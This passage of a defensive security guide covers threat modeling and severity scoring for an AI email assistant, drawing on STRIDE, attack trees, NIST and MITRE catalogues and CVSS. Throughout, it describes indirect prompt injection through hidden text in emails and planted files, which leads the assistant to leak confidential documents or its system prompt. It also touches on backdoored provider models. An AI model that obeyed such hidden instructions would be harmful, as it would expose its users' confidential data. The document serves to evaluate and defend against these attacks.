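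Supply chain controls are only partly sufficient. The company can review its model provider, set security terms in the contract, and require notice of changes and incidents, as it would with any supplier. These measures can't rule out a backdoor in the model, and Kressel and colleagues warn that even a trusted provider may have been compromised without knowing it. Documents that list a model's components or describe its training can help, but not with a flaw the provider hasn't noticed.

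Many of these controls are also what SAFE-AI calls hybrid controls, where the organisation using an AI service inherits part of the protection from the provider and must supply the rest. For instance, the provider might protect the model's parameters from tampering, while the company protects the system prompt and the mail tool. An assessor should see a written division of these duties, since each side may otherwise assume that the other has tested for prompt injection.

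Ordinary controls fall furthest short in handling inputs. Conventional input validation (SI-10) checks properties such as length, format and permitted characters, and a malicious email can pass these checks because it is a valid email. Malware scanners (SI-3) look for harmful code, but the attacker's text may be plain English. SAFE-AI includes both controls for indirect prompt injection, but warns that attackers may use "prompts that do not appear to be malicious". NIST's outline for predictive AI mentions an enhancement, SI-10(5), that restricts inputs to trusted sources. Applied strictly, it would stop an email assistant from reading mail from strangers, which it needs to do.

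The company will probably have more success controlling the assistant's output. A rule in the mail tool that stops confidential documents from leaving the company is an ordinary boundary control, and SP 800-53 has an enhancement for preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10). The rule can miss documents that the assistant has paraphrased or translated, so testers should try sending those as well.

Ordinary contingency planning is enough for an outage. If the assistant is unavailable, staff could handle the 3,000 outside emails a day for a while, at seven or eight per employee, if everyone knew whose job it was. Backups are more complicated because the company can restore its system prompt, settings and documents but has no copy of the provider's model. If the provider has withdrawn that release, the restored assistant will run on a different model, and the old test results may not apply. An assistant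 restored after an attack will also still have the weakness that the attacker exploited.

For contingency planning, the general SP 800-53 catalogue is more useful than the AI-specific SAFE-AI list. SAFE-AI includes only two controls from the contingency family, on policy and backups. SP 800-53 also has a control for testing the contingency plan, CP-4, and a recovery exercise for the assistant can serve as that test.

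### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

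Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but an email that makes an AI assistant send out documents clearly alters the assistant's outputs. Article 15 gives no numerical value for "appropriate", and the Act requires the European Commission to encourage the later development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

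The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The EU set 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general date of application, but postponed it for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that this law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

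The delay also gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards that explain how to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, these standards will create a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows one will count as meeting the matching obligations unless someone shows otherwise. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one for cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Until the EU publishes a reference to a final version, providers will have to justify their own choice of measures and tests.

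An assistant that answers routine business mail is probably not high-risk. If the company started using it to screen job applications, the assistant could fall under the employment category. The company might then count as the system's provider because it built the assistant and put it into service, even though it rents the model.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223 require

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An assessor expects to see a documented process for assessing AI risks, the results of those assessments, and a plan for treating the risks. The organisation must also produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and gives its reasons for leaving out any of the standard's 38 controls. Other evidence includes internal audits, management reviews and assessments of the AI system's impact on people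 and society.

A certificate under this standard applies to the email company's management system. It shows that the company has an orderly process for dealing with AI risks, but an auditor could award it even if no one had tested the assistant with a malicious email.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, deals more directly with AI models and systems. It sets baseline security requirements under 13 principles, from design to the disposal of data and models. An assessor would look for a threat model that includes AI-specific attacks, an inventory of the system's assets, documentation of its data, models and prompts, and evidence that developers tested its security before release. This comes much closer to evaluating the assistant itself but, like MEASURE 2.7, the standard does not set a number of attack attempts or a maximum attack success rate.

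### From "mapped" to "evaluated"

A company that follows several of these documents will want to avoid answering the same question several times. For this purpose, security teams use crosswalks, tables that match the entries in one framework to those in another. SAFE-AI's threat table is an example. It links SP 800-53 to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its row for indirect prompt injection contains the following matches:

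| Attack in ATLAS | Matching controls in SP 800-53 | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051, prompt injection | AC-6, least privilege; AU-6, review of audit records; CM-5, access restrictions for change; SI-3, malicious code protection; SI-4, system monitoring; SI-10, input validation | Attackers can inject prompts from any uncontrolled data source, which limits how effective the controls can be |

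The row helps the email company plan its defences. If the company found that nobody reviewed the assistant's logs, it would discover a gap without running any tests. It could also reuse one piece of evidence, such as a list of the mail tool's permissions, for several frameworks.

A match in a crosswalk means only that someone judged the control relevant to the attack, so the company could mark all six controls as present and still be wrong to report that it has "covered" prompt injection. It may have set up a control for other systems but not for the assistant. Even a control that applies to the assistant may fail to stop the attack.

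Suppose the company installs a scanner that removes white-on-white text from incoming mail, and counts it towards SI-3. If the two emails that succeeded in the pilot test hid their instructions in some other way, they would still succeed, even though the company's crosswalk would list one more control.

An interview might not reveal the problem. One of SAFE-AI's questions under SI-3 covers the mechanisms that scan for indirect prompt injections, and its model answer is a sentence with a blank for the mechanism's name, which could be filled with "a hidden-text scanner". Another question, on robustness against adversarial attacks, comes closer to a measurement, but its model answer has room only for the methods, not the results. Kressel and colleagues intend the questions to supplement a full assessment. NIST's guide to assessing controls, SP 800-53A, includes testing as well as interviewing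 people and examining documents, but testing is the easiest of these to drop when an assessor runs short of time.

It is more reasonable to assume that a control works because it is present when the control is a fixed rule, such as one that keeps the search tool away from confidential documents, than when it is a scanner or a model trained to ignore hidden instructions. Scanners and trained models stop only some attacks, so an assessor learns little from their presence until someone has measured how many they stop.

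Evaluators can make a crosswalk less misleading by adding columns for the date of the last test, the number of attempts and the result, and by entering "not measured" where there is no result. They should also note which control each test examined. The pilot tested the whole assistant, so it can't show which defence, if any, stopped the 96 attempts that failed. To find out, the team would have to repeat the test on the copy with one control switched off at a time.

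## Finding the threats with STRIDE, attack trees and attack catalogues

The AI Risk Management Framework leaves it to the evaluator to find the threats that MEASURE 2.7 covers. Security teams do this by building a threat model, a structured account of what they need to protect, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. For the email assistant, the team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries, lists the threats at each boundary, builds an attack tree for the worst threat, and then chooses what to test.

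These steps are much older than today's AI systems. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE, a widely used method for listing threats, in 1999, according to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*. STRIDE still works for most of the assistant, but the team has to draw the diagram differently and check its list of threats against newer sources.

### Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

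A data flow diagram has four kinds of element, as Hernan, Lambert and colleagues explain in *Threat Modeling* (2006), their account of the method at Microsoft. Processes are running programs, and data stores hold files or records. Data flows carry information from one place to another. Interactors are the people and outside systems at the edges. The team then draws trust boundaries between the parts of the system it trusts and the parts it doesn't.

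In the email assistant, the interactors are employees and the outsiders who exchange email with the company. The data stores are the 20,000 documents and the system prompt, and the processes are the model, the search tool and the mail tool. The data flows as follows:

1. An outside email arrives, or an employee types a request.
2. The company's software joins the text to the system prompt and passes both to the model.
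3. The model requests documents, and the search tool fetches them for the model to read.
4. The model writes a reply, and the mail tool sends it.

One trust boundary separates the company from the strangers who write to it, and a second separates it from the model provider. The text of every document the search tool fetches crosses this second boundary in normal use, which may surprise some staff. A third boundary surrounds the 500 confidential documents.

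Hernan and colleagues give rules for spotting a faulty diagram. Data can't appear from nowhere or vanish, so every data store needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it. A first sketch of the assistant would probably show the search tool reading the documents, but nothing writing them. When the team asks where the documents come from, it may learn that employees save suppliers' brochures and contracts there. If so, people outside the company can get text into a store that the team had drawn as safely inside it.

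### The six STRIDE categories in the email assistant

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have. The team goes through the diagram element by element and considers the kinds of threat that apply to each. In the chart Hernan and colleagues use, all six apply to processes. Only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors.

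The table below lists 13 threats to the assistant. The middle column contains ordinary software threats, and the last column contains threats that arise from the model.

| Category and property at stake | Ordinary software threat | Threat that arises from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, or claiming a false identity (authentication) | 1. A criminal forges a supplier's email address | 2. Hidden text in an email poses as an instruction from the company's developers, and the model accepts it |
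| Tampering, or changing data without authority (integrity) | 3. Someone with a stolen administrator password edits the system prompt | 4. An outsider gets a file with hidden instructions into the document store; 5. Someone plants a backdoor in the provider's model |
| Repudiation, or denying an action (non-repudiation) | 6. An employee denies having told the assistant to send a message, and no log shows who did | 7. The logs contain everything the model read, but nobody can establish which passage made it send a document |
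| Information disclosure (confidentiality) | 8. A badly configured server exposes the document store to the internet | 9. The model follows an outsider's instructions and sends out confidential documents |
| Denial of service (availability) | 10. A flood of emails overwhelms the mail server | 11. An email makes the model search and write at great length, which delays other replies and increases the provider's bill |
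| Elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one should not have (authorisation) | 12. A bug in the mail tool gives ordinary employees an administrator's powers | 13. An outsider with no account uses the assistant to search documents that only staff may read |

The company's security staff already know how to deal with the six ordinary threats. The other seven need more attention, but they overlap. A single malicious email can involve threats 2, 13 and 9, because its hidden text passes for an instruction, gains access to the documents and leaks them. Hernan and colleagues welcome a little redundancy and advise teams not to worry too much about terminology. The overlap matters only when someone counts entries, because testing a single attack could make three rows look finished.

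### Where the method strains

A data flow diagram shows an email as data for the assistant to process. But a language model may also treat the email's text as an instruction, so the sender may be able to control what the assistant does next. The standard STRIDE chart doesn't cover this, because the only threats it lists for a data flow are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. If an attacker sends a malicious email from a genuine address and nobody alters, discloses or blocks it, a team that checks only the data flow will find nothing wrong.

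The team should find the attack when it considers elevation of privilege for the model, but may miss it there too. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines this category as "manipulating a system to gain unauthorized privileges", but the assistant gains none because it already has permission to search the documents and send mail. Every access check passes, and the harm comes from using a legitimate permission for the wrong person. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy". To find such threats, the team can go through the assistant's permissions one by one and work out the worst that could happen if the model used each at the wrong moment. This also reveals harm that needs no attacker, such as the model misreading a customer's query and attaching the wrong file.

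Trust boundaries cause a related problem. Hernan and colleagues conclude that a data flow that stays entirely inside a boundary deserves some effort, but less than one exposed to the internet. In the assistant, ordinary documents travel from the store to the search tool by such a flow. If one of them is a supplier's brochure with hidden instructions, the attacker's text has already crossed the boundary between the company and outsiders, perhaps months earlier. The team should therefore label each flow by who could have written the text, wherever the company now stores it. It should then draw an extra arrow from each flow that could carry an outsider's text to every tool the model can use after reading that text. In the assistant's diagram, both the incoming mail and the document store would have arrows to the mail tool.

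Poisoning is even harder to see in the diagram. It can happen well before deployment, as Mauri and Damiani (2022) point out in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, and the diagram of the running assistant looks the same with or without a backdoor. A second diagram would trace the model's development from the provider's data sources to the release that the company rents. The company can fill in very little of it, but even a mostly blank diagram shows what to ask the provider and which threats to record as "unknown".

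STRIDE also relies on the system staying the same. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* calls threats permanent, as long as the diagram is accurate and the design doesn't change. If the provider replaces the model, every box and arrow in the assistant's diagram remains correct, yet the new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. The label on the model's box should include its release version, so that the diagram is visibly out of date when the model is replaced.

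### Checking the list against attack catalogues

Even experienced teams forget attacks they know about. Hernan and colleagues examine each element of a system that collects sales figures from a company's salespeople. They don't notice that a salesperson could submit the same valid figures twice to win a prize until they turn to a checklist of known attacks. Nothing in the description of the system had brought the attack to mind.

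For AI systems, MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's attack catalogue can serve as the checklist. Mauri and Damiani describe ATLAS as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from red-team demonstrations, real-world observations and academic research. Its case studies help a team see how an attacker might combine techniques. ATLAS complements ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. The email company needs both because its assistant also has a mail server and passwords.

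Vassilev and colleagues, in the 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue, give each attack an identifier. An evaluator can go down the index and write a decision beside every entry. Six of the entries for generative AI might produce these notes for the assistant:

| Entry in NIST's catalogue | Decision for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | Applies; already in the threat table |
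| NISTAML.035, prompt extraction | Applies; new threat: an outsider gets the assistant to include its system prompt in a reply |
| NISTAML.036, leaking information from user interactions | May apply; new threat: the assistant quotes one customer's email to another, if the search tool can fetch old emails |
| NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources | Applies; covers the search and mail tools |
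| NISTAML.033, membership inference | Does not apply to the company's documents, which are not in the model's training data |
| NISTAML.051, model poisoning in the supply chain | Unknown; the company can't inspect how the provider trained the model |

This short exercise adds two possible threats that STRIDE did not reveal. However, the index lists energy-latency attacks, which make a model slow or expensive to run, only under predictive AI, so a team that reads only the generative half could miss the reason to include threat 11. NIST has also noted an error on the page where the index of Vassilev and colleagues begins, so evaluators should record each attack's name and number, along with the edition.

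That edition's section on agent security takes up less than a page, and its two indexes cover only predictive and generative AI. The draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, has a separate index for agents, which NIST says lets readers refer to individual attacks. The email company could then cite a specific attack on agents in its threat table, where it now has to use a general entry such as "compromising connected resources". NIST may change the draft after the comment period, so any citation should include the draft's date, 9 November 2026.

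Vassilev and colleagues do not intend their catalogue to be exhaustive. Both catalogues describe attacks people have already thought of, and neither covers this company's document store or mail tool. They are most useful after the team has made its own list, because people who start from a catalogue may stop at the end of it.

### Building an attack tree for the worst threat

A threat table lists harms but not the ways to cause them. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed putting the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways to reach it on branches below. Schneier's trees have OR nodes, where the attacker needs only one of the branches, and AND nodes, where the attacker has to complete every step.

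For the email company, the worst outcome is that an outsider obtains a document about the planned acquisition. An attacker needs only one of the routes below, but routes A and B each require all of their steps.

- Route A: an email makes the assistant send the document
  1. The email gets past the company's filters
  2. The model follows the hidden instructions
  3. The search tool fetches the document
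  4. The mail tool sends it outside
- Route B: a planted file makes the assistant send the document
  1. An employee saves the attacker's file in the document store
  2. An employee's request leads the search tool to fetch that file, and the model follows the instructions in it
  3. The search tool fetches the confidential document
  4. The mail tool sends it outside
- Route C: the attacker logs in with an employee's stolen password
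- Route D: the attacker bribes an employee
- Route E: the attacker steals the text from the model provider

The tree is useful for comparing controls. If the company excludes confidential documents from searches that an outside email triggers, it closes route A at step 3. Route B stays open, because an employee's request triggers that search. A rule that stops the mail tool from sending confidential documents outside the company would close both routes, except where the assistant has paraphrased or translated the text. Neither control affects the last three routes.

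Teams can also attach values, such as cost, to the branches. In Schneier's method, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its steps. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so route A is currently the cheapest for most attackers. If the company closes routes A and B, the cheapest remaining route may be a stolen password, and further work on the model would do little to protect the acquisition plans. Schneier found something similar in PGP, a program that encrypts email. Users worried about the length of its encryption keys, but an attacker could more easily record what they typed.

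At an AND node, a team can multiply the probabilities of the steps only if the steps are independent, and in a language model they often aren't. For example, a hidden instruction might get the model to search for a document in 10 per cent of attempts and to send a document in 10 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of 1 per cent, but if the model always obeys the second half of the instruction when it obeys the first, the true rate is 10 per cent. It is safer to test the whole route, as the company did in its pilot when it counted the documents that the assistant sent.

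Schneier recommends giving the finished tree to someone else to add whatever is missing, and repeating this over several months if necessary. For the assistant, one reviewer should know how language models fail and another how the company's employees really use the document store.

### Choosing what to test

The company can't test every entry in the table and every route in the tree. Tests are most useful where the harm would be serious and the team doesn't know whether the attack works. Many teams rank threats with severity scores, but even without scores, the team can see from the tree that the pilot, in which 4 of 100 attempts succeeded, covered only route A.

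Route B should therefore come next. Testers could put files with hidden instructions into a copy of the assistant that holds dummy documents, then make everyday employee requests. They would need to repeat each request several times. The rule in the mail tool needs an ordinary software test, plus some attempts with paraphrased and translated documents. For threat 7, the team could stage a leak and give the logs to a colleague who doesn't know which email caused it.

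The company's existing work on passwords and staff covers routes C and D, and the team can cite those results if they are recent. The backdoor stays "unknown". In line with MEASURE 1.1, the team should also record every other threat it decides not to test and explain why.

### Adaptations of STRIDE for AI

Researchers have published several versions of STRIDE for AI, two of which are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani's version starts from assets, such as training data, trained models and the settings used in training. The assessment team lists what each asset should do and how it could fail (failure mode and effects analysis), then matches each failure to a security property and the corresponding STRIDE category. The method therefore covers the training stage, which an ordinary diagram of a running system leaves out.

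Mauri and Damiani applied the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign the measurements they send, so an attacker can't easily add false ones to the training data. However, the energy company adds the labels later, and the signatures don't protect those, so an attacker could switch the labels without changing the measurements.

Their definitions fit the email assistant less well. They define authorisation to mean that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model, which an assistant that reads mail from strangers violates by design. They evaluate their method on this one case and don't compare it with another method or a list of known threats. They acknowledge that a team can't list every failure at the first attempt, and recommend continual updates.

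*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a separate framework with four steps. A team maps data flows and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries", applies an adapted STRIDE table at each boundary, builds attack trees, and selects defences by risk score. The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

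Both the table and the scale could mislead the email company. The table turns each STRIDE category into one kind of AI failure, and information disclosure becomes "model inversion", the recovery of data that a model memorised in training. The assistant's confidential documents were never in the training data, so a team that used only the adapted category would not find threat 9 under it. The likelihood scale gives a 1 to attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, and its example is tampering with a model's parameters. Such an attack can score at most 5, so the framework would rate it "low" however much damage it could do.

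Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the framework on a chatbot that, like the assistant, read customers' emails. They wrote 50 malicious prompts and ran each three times. After they removed formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails, the attack success rate fell from 80 to 15 per cent. Some of the rates for individual types of attack, such as 85 per cent, are impossible with 30 runs per type, so they have presumably been rounded. The results are evidence of how well the two defences worked against those prompts, but almost no evidence about the threat model, which could have missed ten other threats without changing either figure. The framework identified indirect prompt injection, but researchers had described that attack years earlier.

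*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, and context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent works from. Its platform automates the analysis. Several AI models that can read images examine a diagram of the system, and another model combines their findings.

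Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. After training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. They report that the models' errors fell during training but note signs of overfitting, which means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They do not report what share of the real threats ASTRIDE finds or how many of its findings are wrong, so their claim that it significantly improves accuracy has little support.

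For the email company, the seventh category is probably the most useful of these changes. The team can add it to the table and keep the original meanings of the other six. None of the three evaluations compared the method's output with a list of known threats to the system, so they give no estimate of how many threats each method misses.

### Comparisons between tools and between teams

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They took two applications with 70 deliberate weaknesses between them and gave two tools only diagrams and descriptions of the applications. An expert then judged whether each weakness matched any threat a tool listed. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, covered 39 of the 70. The researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language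 model, covered 65.

Microsoft's tool missed all ten weaknesses in the AI customer support feature of one application, a mock bank. It found every weakness in conventional areas such as session management, which is how a website keeps track of logged-in users. A company that relied on this tool for the email assistant might get a good list of ordinary threats but nothing about the model.

The gap between the two totals somewhat overstates ThreMoLIA's advantage, because its 65 includes a combined result from two configurations that received extra documentation. With only the data flow diagram, it covered 46 of the mock bank's 63 weaknesses, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. One round of extra documentation raised ThreMoLIA's figure to 54, but a second lowered it to 52. Adamov and colleagues didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed thousands of threats could have scored well. Even so,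 this is a better test of completeness than agreement with experts, who may have missed the same weaknesses.

Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 threats identified by an AI tool called AegisShield with 243 that experts had listed in 15 case studies, and found that they were similar in meaning. The tool also matched 85.4 per cent of its threats to techniques in ATT&CK. Both results suggest that the tool's threats are plausible, but neither would reveal an attack that both the tool and the experts had missed.

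Studies of human teams are small and mostly cover ordinary software. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, while a team using a variant called eSTRIDE documented 13. The researchers judged a similar number from each team to be correct, 12 from the STRIDE team and all 13 from the eSTRIDE team. They found none to be wrong, but the STRIDE team had described its other 15 threats in too little detail to judge.

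The method may matter less than whether people examine how components interact. In one experiment summarised in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), teams that applied STRIDE to each interaction did better than teams that used another form of STRIDE. In another experiment, people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (descriptions of how someone might abuse a system), but the difference was not statistically significant. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) reports that some student teams defined threats to their software clearly but neglected trust boundaries. Some also proposed defences for single components but not for threats that arose between them. An email assistant is particularly vulnerable to this mistake, because the mail tool, the search tool and the model can each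 work as designed while confidential documents leave the company.

### Signs that a threat model is incomplete

Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model, and the later studies don't provide one that works for every system. A team can't prove that its list is complete, but it can often find out that it isn't. The following signs all point to missing work:

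- a data store in the diagram has no writer, or a tool has no entry in the threat table
- every threat concerns a single component
- nobody has recorded a decision for some of the catalogue entries
- a threat is too vague for a tester to attempt
- the diagram starts on the day of deployment and leaves out where the model and documents came from
- a new reader quickly adds a route to the attack tree
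- a test or a real incident succeeds by a route that the tree doesn't contain

The company can also test its threat modelling the way Adamov and colleagues tested their tools. One employee builds known weaknesses into a copy of the assistant, and another who hasn't seen them produces a threat model from the diagrams. If that threat model includes six of ten weaknesses, the company has some idea of how much its real one may be missing.

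Another method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, needs two teams that work separately. If the first finds *a* threats, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 threats, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14, and the estimated total is 15, so about one is missing. The formula assumes that the teams' findings are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will notice the obvious threats and may miss the same less obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low. If nobody on either team understands language models, their lists could match and still leave out prompt injection.

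## Scoring severity with CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC

A threat model usually contains more weaknesses than a company can deal with at once. Many security teams rank them by severity score, a number or grade for how bad a weakness is. Severity differs from risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the attacker could reach in a particular deployment. CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC are well-known scoring systems that all predate AI assistants that read and send email on their own.

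| System | What the analyst enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | Eight choices about how the attack works and what it damages | A score from 0 to 10 |
| DREAD | Five ratings from 1 to 10 | Their average |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Sixteen ratings from 0 to 9 | One of five grades, from "Note" to "Critical" |
| SSVC | Choices at the branches of a decision tree | One of four priorities, from "Defer" to "Immediate" |

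### How CVSS 3.1 turns eight choices into a score

FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023, but Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) write in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* that version 3.1 is still the most used.

The analyst chooses a value for each of eight properties and writes the values in a line called a vector. For a network attack of low complexity, the vector begins AV:N/AC:L. The following values fit the main threat to the email assistant, which is an outside email with hidden instructions.

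| Property | Value | Meaning for the assistant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker sends the email over the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | No special conditions stand in the attacker's way | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | No employee has to do anything | 0.85 |
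| Scope (S) | Changed | The harm reaches beyond the component with the flaw | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | Confidential documents leave the company | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | None | The attacker alters no data | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None | The assistant keeps running | 0 |

The formulas come from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first four weights give the exploitability:

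exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The analyst then combines the three kinds of damage into one figure, 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56, and puts it into the impact formula for a changed scope:

impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.99

For a changed scope, the base score is 1.08 times the sum of the two results, up to a maximum of 10. Here that is 8.51, which CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, giving 8.6. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "High", and scores from 9.0 are "Critical".

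### Why a partial defence may not change the score

Suppose an attack with this vector succeeds against a different assistant in 60 per cent of attempts, and the assistant's developers then add a defence that cuts the rate to 6 per cent. The score stays at 8.6, because none of the eight properties records a success rate.

An analyst could decide that the defence has made the attack more complex and change attack complexity (AC) from Low to High. Its weight falls from 0.77 to 0.44, exploitability falls to 2.22, and the score becomes 6.8, which is "Medium". But the formula sets no threshold for how low the success rate must be to justify this change. AC also has only two values, so a much better defence that let through 0.6 per cent of attempts would get the same 6.8.

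A score that ignores the success rate is partly defensible, because attackers can try repeatedly. Even at a 6 per cent success rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 46 per cent, down from near certainty before the defence. The improvement therefore matters a great deal if the company notices and blocks attackers quickly, but very little otherwise. CVSS has no input for that either.

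### Adjusting a score to one deployment

A base score describes a reasonable worst case across all deployments of a product. According to FIRST's *User Guide* to version 3.1, if an attack works only in a certain configuration, the analyst should assume that configuration, provided it is reasonable. An analyst scoring the weakness in the rented language model would therefore assume a deployment much like the email assistant's, even if most of the provider's customers used the model only to draft text.

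The company can correct for this with CVSS's optional environmental metrics, which let it replace base values with values for its own system. The results below come from the same formula.

| Situation | Changed value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant as deployed | None | 8.6 |
| An employee must approve every reply | User interaction: Required | 7.4 |
| The mail tool blocks confidential documents, but a little paraphrased text gets out | Confidentiality: Low | 5.8 |
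| The mail tool blocks all confidential material | Confidentiality: None | 0 |

The model is equally easy to fool in all four rows. The score reflects the effect of a rule in the mail tool well, because the rule changes what an attacker can achieve. It reflects the effect of human approval poorly. A careful employee might stop nearly every leak and a hurried one hardly any, but the score is 7.4 in both cases.

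These adjustments take work that only the company can do. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends making them, but public databases typically provide only the base score, which is therefore all that many organisations will see.

### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) removes Scope. Analysts now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and the harm to other systems separately, with three values for each. This suits AI agents because the damage often occurs in whatever the agent's tools can reach. Analysts still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. For the email assistant, they could reasonably treat the document store as part of the vulnerable system or as a separate one.

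Version 4.0 also makes clear that attack complexity doesn't cover a low success rate. FIRST states that it "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. The value High now applies when an attacker has to get round a security measure, and FIRST adds that the attack always fails if the attacker doesn't. This fits a model trained to ignore hidden instructions badly, because an attacker who doesn't try to get round the training will still sometimes succeed. Low doesn't fit much better, since FIRST associates it with "repeatable success".

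A new property, attack requirements, comes closer. Its value is Present when success depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control. FIRST's example is a race condition, which an attacker can exploit only when two operations happen to coincide, perhaps after several attempts. Randomness in a language model's output has a similar effect. But attack requirements also has only two values, Present and None. An analyst who chose Present for an attack that succeeds 6 per cent of the time could hardly choose None for one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so the defence would again leave the score unchanged.

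Two other changes help evaluators. The user interaction metric now has three values, which separate attacks that only need someone to use the system as usual from those that need them to take a deliberate step. Scores also have labels that show what went into them. CVSS-B is a base score alone, and CVSS-BTE also includes details of the environment and threat information, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

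FIRST tells analysts to assume the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its default defences. This assumption suits adaptive attacks. A defence that the company adds itself, such as its own mail filter, belongs in the environmental metrics.

### Ratings in DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating

Microsoft developed DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The analyst rates each from 1 to 10 and averages the ratings. An average below 4 is low, and 7 or more is high.

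An attack's success rate fits naturally under reproducibility in DREAD. Suppose an analyst rates a prompt injection attack 8, 8, 8, 7 and 6 on the five DREAD factors, for an average of 7.4, or "High". If a new defence makes the attack much less reliable, the analyst might lower reproducibility from 8 to 3, which would reduce the average to 6.4, or "Medium". But DREAD has no rule for converting a success rate into a rating, so a colleague with the same test results might lower reproducibility only to 6, which would keep the attack at "High". Mansour Bahar and Wazan give this subjectivity as one reason many teams have moved to more structured systems.

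OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, reduces the guesswork in its Risk Rating Methodology by describing what most of the numbers mean. Eight ratings concern likelihood. For the email assistant, the team might enter these:

| Likelihood factor | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | Some technical skills | 3 |
| Motive | High reward | 9 |
| Opportunity | No access or resources required | 9 |
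| Number of possible attackers | Anonymous internet users | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | Easy | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | Easy | 5 |
| Attackers' awareness of the weakness | Public knowledge | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Logged without review | 8 |

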